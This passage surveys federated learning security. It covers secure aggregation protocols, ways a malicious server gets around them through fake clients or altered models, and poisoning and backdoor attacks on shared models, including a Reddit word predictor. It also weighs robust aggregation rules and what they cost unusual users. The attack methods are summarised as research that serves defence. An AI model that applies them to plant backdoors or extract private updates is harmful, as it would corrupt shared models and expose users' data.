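| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

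Doubling the number of clients roughly tripled the time when some of them dropped out. Each client's own work took less than two seconds.

*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduced this overhead by having each client share masks with only a few others. In a group of 10,000, sharing with about 300 is enough to guarantee that the server can read a client's update only in a sum with at least 5,000 others, even if 5 per cent of clients are corrupt and another 5 per cent drop out. In the version for honest-but-curious servers, the overhead per client with a billion clients is the same as it was with a thousand under the older protocol.

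Clients still had to be online at the same time for several steps. If ten suitable phones check in every second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and the first phones may go offline before the last ones arrive. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) removed the wait by letting each client send a single message whenever it is ready.

Willow relies on a small committee, which could be 100 phones or a few servers run by someone else. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key, then encrypts that key so only the committee can decrypt it. Encrypted values can be added without decrypting them, so the server can add up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee then decrypts only the sum of the keys.

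In the earlier example, the clients could lock 5, 3 and 9 by adding the keys 20, 70 and 35, which gives 25, 73 and 44. Modulo 100, these locked values add up to 42 and the keys add up to 25, so the server subtracts 25 from 42 and gets 17. In Willow, the keys are much shorter than the updates, so the committee's work does not grow with the size of the model.

Willow relies on more than half of the committee refusing to collude with the server, rather than on a majority of clients being honest. Any number of clients may be dishonest, and they need no registry of identities. If the server might be malicious, committee members also need a registry of their own keys, and a second committee with an honest majority must check that the server has counted no client twice and is not asking to open the sum of just a few clients' updates.

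For an update with 100,000 entries, a client uploads 494 kilobytes and takes up to 1.8 seconds to prove that it made its encrypted key properly. The server takes about 0.4 seconds to check each proof, more than 100 times as long as the closest comparable designs take per client. Even so, Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that the computing for a million clients would cost under 50 US cents.

Other researchers are working on the remaining burdens. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) proposes a rival design in which each client also takes part in a single step, and *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the committee's work.

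Suliman and Leith noted in 2022 that Google's keyboard, Gboard, still lacked secure aggregation six years after it was first proposed. Zhang and colleagues reported the following year that Gboard had begun using it. Gascón and Raykova write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that Google has used two generations of the technology at scale, but that it did not spread further because phones had to stay online. Their new system needs one message per phone and runs inside protected hardware as a second safeguard. Google plans to use it first to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, rather than to train a model.

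### How a malicious server can defeat it

The server's operator can get around secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. One way is a Sybil attack, which uses fake clients. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a version in which one real user is grouped with fake clients that all send zeros, so the sum equals that user's update. In systems where every phone adds a small part of the noise, the fake clients can also leave out their share, so the real update has much less noise than intended.

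The usual defence against fake clients is to certify clients' identities, which requires someone to decide who counts as a real client. *STAR* (2021), a system for collecting statistics privately, treats fake clients as an unavoidable risk of aggregation and relies on outside checks like this to prevent them. Willow does not prevent them either, because it lets clients join without a registry and so cannot tell a thousand people from one operator with a thousand accounts. The Willow paper suggests differential privacy to limit the damage.

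A server can also get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can send the real model to one target and a sabotaged version to everyone else. The sabotaged model always produces an update of zero, whatever data the client trains it on. The protocol still runs correctly, but the sum the server receives is just the target's update. The attack takes one round and works however many real clients are in the group.

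Clients could notice an update made up entirely of zeros, but Pasquini and colleagues also devised a subtler attack that reveals one fact about the target's data, such as whether it includes a particular photo. The attack affects only two parameters, about 0.0007 per cent of the image classifier they tested. The other clients' updates look normal except that they are zero for those two parameters, where the target's update is non-zero only if the photo is present. In their tests the attack was right about 99 per cent of the time when clients trained on up to 128 images at once, and at least 96 per cent with larger batches.

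Secure aggregation was vulnerable because its designers treated updates as private inputs that clients bring to the protocol. In federated learning, clients compute their updates from a model the server sends them, so their power to propose changes depends heavily on whoever supplies that model.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest several remedies:

| Remedy | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|
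| Clients refuse to continue if their update is all zeros | Costs almost nothing, but misses the two-parameter attack |
| Clients exchange signed copies or fingerprints of the model they received | Often needs an extra round of messages, as well as a trusted registry |
| Clients compute their masks from the model as well as from their shared secret | Needs no extra round, but still needs a registry, and clients cannot train on different versions |
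| Each phone adds enough noise to hide its own update | Reduces the model's accuracy, and whatever still leaks can be traced to the target |

Masks that depend on the model are the neatest of these. Suppose B receives a different model from A and C. Its copies of the AB and BC masks are then, say, 61 and 8 instead of 20 and 35, so it sends 50 instead of 18. The masks no longer cancel, and the server gets a meaningless total of 49. The server can still send the same harmful model to everyone. It might then learn that somebody in the group has a certain photo, but not who.

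### What happens to the power to inspect

When secure aggregation works as intended, the server can no longer inspect individual updates, and that power does not pass to anyone else. Clients cannot see one another's updates, and Willow's committee sees only a sum of keys. The operator still chooses the task, writes the training program, admits clients and decides which model to release.

Under secure aggregation, the operator can reject updates less precisely. In the 2017 protocol, it can discard a total that looks obviously wrong and try again with different clients. It can also leave out a client by treating it as a dropout, and even in Willow a malicious server can exclude honest clients. But the operator cannot reject a particular update because of what is in it, so a client that sends double its true value may well go unnoticed and gain more write authority than the rules allow. In 2017,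 Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that proving a single update was within range would take more resources than the entire protocol, but *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) later made such checks practical.

Secure aggregation also hides who contributed what. In the three-client example, three non-negative whole numbers can add up to 17 in 171 ways, and the server cannot determine which is correct. This protects users, because someone who recovers a private phrase from the total still cannot tell who typed it. It also protects anyone who deliberately contributes something harmful, because the operator may know which several thousand phones took part in the round but not which of them was responsible. Bonawitz and colleagues left identifying abusive clients to future work, noting that it often adds several more steps to a protocol.

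The server is unlikely to be able to separate individual updates by comparing many rounds. Pasquini and colleagues discuss an earlier method for doing this, which combines the sums from several rounds with a record of who took part in each. It works only if the server keeps sending the same model and clients keep training on the same data. Most phones in a large system also take part only once.

An operator that discovers a harmful change can still go back to an older version of the model, but loses everything honest clients have contributed since that version.

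## Malicious clients and robust aggregation

Secure aggregation protects clients' updates from a server operator who wants to read them, but it does not prevent a client from sending a harmful update. Poisoning means contributing data, updates or feedback to corrupt a model. Federated learning is exposed to it because the operator cannot see how each client produced its update.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the text or images on a phone and lets the ordinary training program turn them into an update. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the training software and writes the update directly. Some attacks are untargeted, meant to make the model worse at everything. Others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Robust aggregation is a family of rules for combining clients' updates, designed to keep a minority of malicious clients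 from steering the model.

### Why a plain mean fails

Suppose five phones propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 26 to the same parameter. The mean is 6.0, although four of the phones proposed changes of about 1. The fifth phone could have moved the mean to almost any value, because nothing limits the number it sends. Adding more phones doesn't help much, since the attacker can send a larger number.

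Another weakness of federated averaging in its original form is that it weights clients by how many examples they report having, so a malicious client can gain influence by exaggerating. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, uses an unweighted mean to prevent this.

### Four other ways to combine updates

The median is the middle value when the proposals are in order. Here it is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the last phone had sent 26 million. For a whole update, the server takes a separate median for each parameter.

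The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.03.

Clipping keeps every client's proposal but limits its size. With a limit of 2, the proposal of 26 becomes 2, the total falls to 6.0, and the mean falls to 1.2.

Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one. It gives update $\Delta_i$ a score based on its distance from its nearest neighbours:

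$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$, $n$ is the number of clients in the round, and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the designer wants to withstand. The update with the lowest score becomes the result for the round. With five phones and $f=1$, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. A proposal of 1.0 scores $0^2+0.1^2=0.01$, the proposals of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the proposal of 26 scores about 1,245. Krum therefore picks 1.0. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

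| Rule | Result in the example | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | Nothing against an attacker | Every client is honest |
| Median | 1.0 | Each parameter's change stays within the range that honest clients proposed | Fewer than half the clients are malicious |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | The same as the median | There are no more malicious clients than values dropped from each end |
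| Krum | 1.0 | The chosen update lies close to many others, and training still converges | $n$ is greater than $2f+2$, and honest clients have similar data |
| Mean after clipping at 2 | 1.2 | One client adds at most $2/n$ to the result | The server enforces the limit |

Researchers have proved that training converges, meaning it settles on a model, with the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. But according to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks, all three proofs assume that every client has the same amount of data, drawn from the same source. Phones don't meet that condition, because people write about different things in different ways.

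Even when the assumptions hold, a change within the honest range can still be harmful. Suppose three honest phones send −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, which average +0.1. If two malicious phones both send −0.2, the median of all five is −0.2, so the parameter moves the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues describe several attacks that exploit this by sending small changes that look normal.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Clipping needs about as much as a plain mean, while Krum compares every pair of updates, which is about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 phones. To apply any of these rules itself, the server must examine individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

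### The first backdoor experiments

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues carried out the first backdoor experiments on federated models. They argued that an attacker who controls a client's training software has far more power than one who controls only its data, and they tested this by simulating two federations.

In one experiment, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, with ten participants taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds while classifying everything else correctly. Different trials targeted green cars (only 30 photos in the collection), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a striped wall (12). The researchers gave the attacker all of these photos except three kept for testing.

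The other federation trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts. It treated 83,293 users as participants and picked 100 per round. Here the attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name.

In the simplest trial, one malicious participant took part in a single round and enlarged its update so that averaging would not dilute the backdoor. The shared model's accuracy immediately rose to almost 100 per cent on the backdoor task, without falling on ordinary inputs. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training, but even a weak word-prediction backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned data failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

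Bagdasaryan and colleagues also gave the attacker more participants and let it attack repeatedly. For images, controlling 1 per cent of participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20 per cent. For word prediction, eight participants, or 0.01 per cent, were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent. The paper's introduction puts the number needed with data poisoning alone at 400, but its results section gives 2.5 per cent, which would be about 2,080.

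Backdoors lasted longest when honest participants had little data resembling the trigger. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, probably because green cars looked more like the honest participants' photos. Common phrases also made poor triggers, because other people's posts soon retrained the model to predict the usual ending. If honest participants had also held photos with the chosen feature, the model would have forgotten the backdoor sooner.

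Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum, a robust aggregation rule, could make their attack stronger. Krum selects a single client's update instead of averaging them all, so when it selects a malicious one, no honest updates dilute it. Differential privacy, which clips updates and adds noise, weakened the attack but also made the model less accurate.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues showed that clipping could weaken a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied with *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). According to Zhang and colleagues, this attack used edge cases, which are genuine inputs that seldom appear in anyone's training data. One example mixed modern handwritten digits with more varied ones from historical documents. The attackers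 also kept their updates within the clipping limit.

The edge-case attack showed that an update within the clipping limit can still push the model in a harmful direction. If no honest client has data on the same inputs, no honest update will counteract it.

### How many phones an attacker could control

Many papers on poisoning assumed that attackers controlled 20 to 50 per cent of clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues called this unrealistic for deployed systems. They pointed out that controlling 25 per cent of clients for a keyboard app with a billion installs would mean controlling 250 million phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which ran a deployed federated learning system.

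They estimated that an attacker could poison the data on at most 0.1 per cent of phones, and could control the training software on at most 0.01 per cent. Controlling the software is harder because the attacker has to break into each phone, avoid detection, and have skilled engineers who can keep up with changes to the training program. Buying the phones would cost about $25 each. They argued that anyone with that much control over so many phones could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

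Shejwalkar and colleagues then designed stronger untargeted attacks and tested them at these lower fractions. With a plain mean, their introduction gives the following accuracies:

| Task | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients | Altered software on 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

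They concluded that even a plain mean was highly robust. The results for altered software hardly support that, because accuracy fell by 9 points for shopping records and 10 for handwriting. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a smaller fall, from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82, significant for a working product. The handwriting figures are also inconsistent, since the results section gives losses of about 2 points for altered software and 5 for poisoned data.

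Their case for simple defences is stronger. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most 1 point at these fractions. Even with 1 per cent of clients compromised, the loss stayed below 1 point in most settings. They also ran the strongest software attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients compromised. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean fully withstood it, and with clipping, accuracy fell by less than 5 points. Clipping generally protected the model about as well as the rules that need more computation, so they saw little need for anything more elaborate. Capping the amount of data each client could use was enough to stop most data poisoning.

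The plain mean's resistance to malicious clients depends on the size of each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this resistance to most rounds containing no malicious clients, but their simulated rounds used 25 to 50 clients. If 0.01 per cent of clients have altered software, a round of 50 has only a 0.5 per cent chance of including one. Google's keyboard models used 6,500 phones per round, which raises the chance to 48 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that larger rounds made software attacks on the plain mean more damaging. Google leaves clipping to the phones, so altered software could also skip it.

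The estimated percentages can also amount to very few phones when the population is small. An attacker who needed 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would have to buy 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. Google's separate model for Portugal had only about 830,000 available phones, so the same percentage would be 83 phones, costing about $2,100. The attacker would still have to get past Android's security checks and pay the engineers, but the cost of the phones protects a small language community much less than a large one.

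Shejwalkar and colleagues consider software attacks unlikely in federations of institutions, because an attacker would have to break into a hospital or bank and stay inside its systems, or persuade it to breach a contract.

### Backdoors as a reply

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. A backdoor needs to change the model's behaviour on just a few inputs, so overall accuracy can stay high while the attack succeeds. In the Reddit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight malicious participants made up 0.01 per cent of the total, the same fraction that Shejwalkar and colleagues later called realistic. However, that experiment combined updates with a plain mean, and clipping would have shrunk the enlarged updates the attack relied on.

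Dao and colleagues tested backdoors against a range of aggregation rules in 2025. In their main image experiment, the attacker controlled ten of the 100 clients, and ten clients took part in each round. The malicious clients either all sent enlarged updates in a single round or sent normal-sized updates whenever the server picked them during 300 rounds. The table gives the percentage of images containing the attacker's trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker intended. A fixed trigger is a patch of pixels that stays the same, and a tuned trigger is one the attacker adjusts to suit the current model.

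| Rule | One round, fixed trigger | 300 rounds, fixed trigger | 300 rounds, tuned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.4 | 58.2 | 96.9 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 98.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 31.9 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 90.0 |

Clipping stopped the sudden attack but did little against the patient one. Krum worked much better than clipping against the patient attack but failed against the sudden one, because the enlarged malicious updates were closer to one another than the honest updates were to one another. The patient attack with a fixed trigger was more successful under the trimmed mean than under a plain mean.

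Another tuned trigger succeeded every time against all five aggregation rules, but the rules' failure only partly explains this. Dao and colleagues report that such a trigger could fool the model up to 60 per cent of the time before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates. The attacker had found an existing weakness in the image classifier as well as planting a new one.

These results show that clipping cannot be relied on to stop backdoors in general. But the attacker controlled 10 per cent of clients, a thousand times the fraction that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for altered software, so the results don't show that Google's keyboard is easy to backdoor. A small group of patient attackers would be much less likely to succeed against a system with clipping, noise and thousands of phones per round.

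### Uneven data and attacks that adapt

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. They used two image collections, two training methods, and both even and uneven splits of the data, giving 2,040 combinations. With uneven data, they found almost no robust defence against either data or model poisoning.

In one set of tests, clients learned to recognise handwritten digits and reported after every training step. Under model poisoning, average accuracy with the median was 91.9 per cent when clients had similar data, but only 52.3 per cent when their data differed. Accuracy fell from 70.4 to 45.5 per cent with Krum, and from 72.6 to 39.8 per cent with the trimmed mean. When honest updates vary widely, a harmful one no longer stands out. Random noise and reversed updates, the simplest attacks in the benchmark, were among the most damaging.

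Every client in these tests took part in every round, as hospitals might but phones do not. The benchmark is therefore more informative about small federations than about the systems Shejwalkar and colleagues had in mind. Its results on uneven data still matter for phones, because data also varies among honest phone users, which makes a malicious one harder to spot.

Other researchers have designed attacks that adapt to the defence. In *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) describe an attacker that uses each new version of the shared model as feedback and adjusts how closely its updates resemble honest ones. Across nine defences and two image collections, the adaptive attack's success rate averaged about 72 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for an ordinary backdoor attack. They report this as an increase of 47 per cent, meaning percentage points.

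That average combines very different outcomes. On CIFAR-10, attack success rose from 3 to 100 per cent against Krum, but only from 18 to 29 per cent against the median. On pictures of clothing, the adaptive attack did slightly worse against the median than the ordinary one did. McGaughey and colleagues suggest that the attacker gets a less useful signal from rules that combine each parameter separately. Their federation had ten clients with similar data, including one attacker that took part in every round. An attacker on a phone would have far fewer chances to learn from feedback.

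In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) directly challenge Shejwalkar and colleagues. Earlier attacks usually required malicious clients to coordinate, which takes more resources and makes the attacks easier to detect. Their attack is untargeted, and each infected device works alone, as ordinary malware often does. It usually did more damage than earlier coordinated attacks. With 20 per cent of clients infected, it cut the accuracy of a digit classifier by 7 to 81 points, depending on the defence.

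Independent attackers weaken one part of the cost argument, because nobody has to run a network that directs them. But the papers still disagree about what share of clients attackers could compromise. Mouri and colleagues found that some defences failed with 5 per cent of clients infected, which is 500 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues gave for altered software. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware to argue that an attacker could infect a modest share of phones, but they do not show that anyone has done so in a federated system. They also did not test plain clipping, the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues favoured.

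The two papers are therefore largely compatible. Simple defences appear adequate against untargeted attacks on a large phone system if the operator keeps out fake clients and enforces clipping. Nobody in this dispute has shown that they are adequate against backdoors, or when an attacker controls several per cent of a small population. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers still use such different data and attack settings that it is hard to judge how defences would perform in practice.

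### What happens to unusual users

Robust rules are suspicious of updates that differ from the rest, but honest people can differ too. Suppose eight phones are training a keyboard model. Seven propose no change to a parameter, while the eighth, whose owner writes in a dialect, proposes a change of 1. The mean is 0.125, so the model moves a little towards the dialect. The median is 0, and the speaker has no effect. Adding more dialect speakers shows how the rules divide influence:

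| Rule | 1 speaker in 8 | 3 speakers in 8 | 5 speakers in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Mean after clipping at 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.313 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one from each end | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Krum, with $f=1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mean resembles proportional representation, since each person's influence is proportional to their share of the group. The median is closer to a majority vote on each parameter. Under the median, three speakers out of eight have no more write authority than one, and five get everything they proposed.

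Clipping reduces minorities' influence less. A limit of 2 would leave all the mean's results in this example unchanged, and a limit of 0.5 would only halve them. Clipping can still shrink unusual users' updates more than typical users', because a model that fits someone's writing badly may need a larger update to correct it.

Taking the median could be especially damaging to a word predictor. In the Reddit model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, 94 per cent of the parameters belonged to lists of numbers representing individual words. A participant changed a word's list only if the word appeared in their posts. If fewer than half the participants in a round used a word, most would propose no change to its list, and the median change would be zero. The model would stop learning the lists for less common words, even if nobody was attacking it.

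Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that rejecting outlying updates defeats the purpose of federated learning, which is to learn from varied and unusual data. They say a server should accept even updates that fit the current model badly or differ greatly from it. But accepting them also makes attacks easier to hide. A rule that measures only the distance between updates can't distinguish an update that teaches the model a dialect from one that plants a backdoor, since both may come from a small group trying to change what the model does with rare inputs.

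Overall accuracy gives only a rough idea of what minorities lose. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, with uneven data spread across 1,000 clients and no attack. The mean, the trimmed mean and clipping all reached 86.6 per cent. The median reached 84.2 and Krum only 46.9, since Krum throws away all but one update in each round. The median's loss of 2.4 points could still be serious for a small group. If a group supplied 2 per cent of the test examples, the model could fail on every one of them and lose only 2 points overall.

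Defences that try to identify malicious clients can also exclude honest ones. Dao and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the clients FLDetector excluded in rounds with an attacker were honest. Against the fixed-trigger backdoor, about 96 per cent of the clients flagged by another defence, FLAME, were honest. Flagging clients at random would have been more accurate than FLAME, because at least one in ten clients in those rounds was malicious.

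Some defences, such as FoolsGold, reduce the weight of clients whose updates are unusually similar, rather than unusually different, because one attacker may be operating all of them. That could protect a lone dialect speaker, but a close-knit community whose members write alike might look like a single attacker with many phones.

In the mimic attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, malicious clients all copy the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data extra weight at the expense of everyone else's. The copied update is genuine, so a search for abnormal updates will not find it. The attack lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across all the defences in the benchmark from 71.2 to 65.5 per cent.

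### Letting the operator define normal

The most consistent defence in several of these tests was FLTrust, which doesn't rely on a majority of clients. The operator keeps a small set of trusted examples, and the server uses them to compute its own update each round. A client's update gets full weight if it points in the same direction as the server's, and none if it is at a right angle or points backwards. The server also scales every client's update to the same length as its own.

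In the digit tests with uneven data, FLTrust kept accuracy at 88.3 per cent, compared with 52.3 per cent for the median. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust whenever the operator can collect suitable examples, and Multi-Krum otherwise. They used only 100 trusted examples in their tests.

This protection gives the operator more control over what the model learns. The operator already chooses the task and the training program, and with FLTrust its own examples also determine how much each client's update counts. If those examples contain only standard Portuguese, an update from a dialect speaker may get little weight or none. Mouri and colleagues found that accuracy on shopping records fell from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent when they made the trusted set less balanced, raising one category's share from 10 to 70 per cent. Dao and colleagues object to the method, arguing that a server with clean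 data of its own contradicts the privacy purpose of federated learning.

Bucketing is an attempt to make outlier rules fairer to varied clients. It shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and then applies a rule such as Krum to the group averages. Averaging an unusual update with a few ordinary ones makes it look less extreme. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, however, bucketing had the lowest average accuracy of any defence under model poisoning on both image collections, and did worse than a plain mean.

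Personalisation instead lets each phone adjust its own copy of the shared model to its owner's data, so a dialect speaker could get useful suggestions even if the server ignored their updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues caution that personalisation cannot fix a badly corrupted shared model, so the operator would still need a defence. Personalisation also gives the speaker control over only their own copy. Another speaker of the dialect would start with a model that had learned nothing from the first speaker.

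## Checking an update without seeing it

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare one client's update with the others, but secure aggregation stops the server from seeing any individual update. Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, call this a fundamental tension between privacy and robustness. The problem rests on four premises:

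1. The server may learn only the sum of the updates.
2. To catch a malicious update, someone must compare it with the others.
3. One server does all the combining and checking.
4. The work must be cheap enough to repeat every round.

A server that sees only the sum of the updates cannot compare them, and no other party is there to do it. Comparing them in encrypted form is possible but usually takes too much computation. Malicious updates therefore get through unless the designer lets the server see more than the sum, adds another party to compare the updates, or accepts the extra computation.

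| Approach | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Clients prove that their updates are short enough | Comparison, since each update only has to meet a limit |
| Two independent servers check pieces of each update | The single server, and usually comparison too |
| The server compares the sums of small groups | Revealing only the overall sum |
| Clients compute distances between hidden updates | Low cost |
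| The server sees every update and proves that it filtered them correctly | Hiding updates from the server |

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) shows that clients can compute the distances Krum needs from secret pieces of one another's updates. Sharing the checking among clients can require a lot of communication, though. Bell and colleagues give the example of EIFFeL, an earlier system in which clients check one another's updates. With 100 clients and only 10,000 parameters, each client had to transfer 94 megabytes, about 3,000 times the size of its update.

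### Proving that an update is short

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added such proofs to secure aggregation so that a server could enforce a clipping limit on updates it could not read.

The client first publishes a commitment to each number in its update. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment hides the number and prevents the client from changing it later. Anyone can add commitments without opening them, so commitments to 2 and 3 combine into a commitment to 5.

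To show that a hidden number lies between 0 and 7, the client can commit to its three binary digits and prove that each is 0 or 1. The server multiplies these commitments by 4, 2 and 1, adds them, and checks that the result matches the original commitment. The client uses the same kind of proof to show that the squares of all its numbers sum to at most the square of the length limit.

Each number also needs its own limit, because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers wrap at 100, an entry of 10 has a square of 100, which becomes 0, and the update appears to have no length.

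A client could still prove that its update is short and then ruin the sum by using the wrong mask. In ACORN, the system Bell and colleagues designed, the version that removes cheaters makes each pair of clients commit to the mask they share, so the server can spot a mismatch. The table compares how much data each client transfers in a group of 1,000 with about 262,000 parameters:

| Method | Data per client |
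|---|---|
| Sending the update openly | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 1,030 KB |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB |
| ACORN, detecting cheating | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN, removing cheaters | 1,350 KB |

With the detection version, a client needs less than 80 seconds on a laptop to prove that each of 250,000 numbers is within a limit, but a single cheating client can force the server to abandon the round. The other version removes the cheater and continues. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages for 1,000 clients, while the paper's own system needs three. Both guarantee privacy only against an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn clients' data.

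Someone also has to choose the limit on update length. Honest updates usually shrink during training, so a fixed limit gives attackers more influence later on. Lycklama and colleagues suggest asking clients to report the lengths of their updates and setting the limit at 1.5 times the median. A minority of false reports cannot move the median far, but the server learns the length each client reports.

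### Splitting an update between two servers

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) splits each client's data between servers run by different organisations. With two servers and numbers that wrap around to 0 at 100, a client might split the value 5 into 62 and 43. Either piece alone looks random. Each server adds up the pieces it receives from all clients, and adding the two servers' totals gives the overall sum.

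On its own, this lets a client cheat by answering a yes-or-no question with 50 instead of 0 or 1. A valid answer $x$ satisfies $x(x-1)=0$, so Prio makes the client prove that its answer does. The client does the multiplication itself, encodes the inputs and result as polynomials, and splits these between the servers. The servers then test the polynomials at a random point. A false result would make the test fail at almost every point, so the servers would almost certainly catch it.

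Rathee, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *ELSA*, applied the two-server approach to the length of model updates. The servers have to add up the squares of numbers that neither can see, which they can do with help from the client. Suppose one entry is 5. The client also picks a random number, say 3, and splits 5, 3 and the square of 3 between the servers. The servers combine their pieces to reveal only the difference, 5 − 3 = 2. They can then use the identity

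$$x^2=a^2+2(x-a)a+(x-a)^2$$

with $x=5$ and $a=3$, which gives $9+12+4=25$. Each server computes its piece of the answer from its pieces of 9 and 3, so neither learns the 5. A client might supply 10 instead of 9 as the square of 3, so the servers also check these helper numbers. ELSA uses a more general version of this method.

ELSA ran up to 305 times as fast as RoFL and up to eight times as fast as Prio. Protecting privacy even when one server is malicious added only 7 to 25 per cent to its running time. But a malicious server can still falsify the sum or let an oversized update through. It could also expose one honest client's update by excluding all the other honest clients, so the honest server won't reveal a sum with too few contributors.

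Mozilla's Firefox browser has used two-server designs to collect usage statistics, but Ma and colleagues doubt that many organisations would use them for federated learning. A company that runs both servers itself can rarely keep them truly separate, and bringing in an outside operator adds cost and risk. In ELSA, the application's developer arranges the second server, so clients have to trust the developer's choice of partner.

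### Comparing groups instead of clients

Velicheti and colleagues keep a single server and use a form of bucketing, which puts clients into random groups. Secure aggregation hides each client's update within its group, and a rule such as Krum compares the group averages.

Larger groups protect privacy better but weaken the defence, because one malicious client can spoil a whole group. In one experiment, 12 of 60 clients trained on deliberately wrong labels. About half of random groups of three would contain no attacker, compared with about a quarter of groups of six. Krum and the trimmed mean both worked with groups of three, and accuracy fell as the groups grew.

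Honest clients in a group spoiled by a bad update lose their influence for that round. Velicheti and colleagues therefore suggest regrouping the same updates several times, but this gives the server more information about each client. With four clients in pairs, three groupings can give the server the sums A + B, A + C and B + C, from which it can work out A's update.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a similar design in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* but assume that the server never poses as a client. That assumption is important in small groups, because a server with two fake clients in a group of three could read the third client's update.

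### Checking the server's sum

Clients may also want proof that the server added their updates correctly. A dishonest operator could save money by skipping some updates, or plant a backdoor in the result.

Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, describes a cheap check. Clients use a secret list of random numbers that they keep from the server. Each client multiplies the numbers in its update by the matching secret numbers and adds the results to get a single number, called a tag:

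$$b_i=\sum_j w_{ij}k_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is number $j$ in client $i$'s update, and $k_j$ is the matching secret number. If the secret list is (2, 7), an update of (5, 1) has the tag 17 and an update of (3, 4) has the tag 34. The updates sum to (8, 5), whose tag is 51, which matches 17 + 34. If the server announces (8, 6) instead, the tag is 58 and the clients know something is wrong. A server that knew the secret list could announce (15, 3), which also has the tag 51.

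In Zhou's design, a client with an update of 20,000 numbers spends 18 milliseconds preparing it and 9.5 milliseconds checking the sum. The design assumes that its two servers do not collude and that clients follow the protocol. If a server colludes with even one client, that client can submit the server's forgery as its own update, and the check will not detect it.

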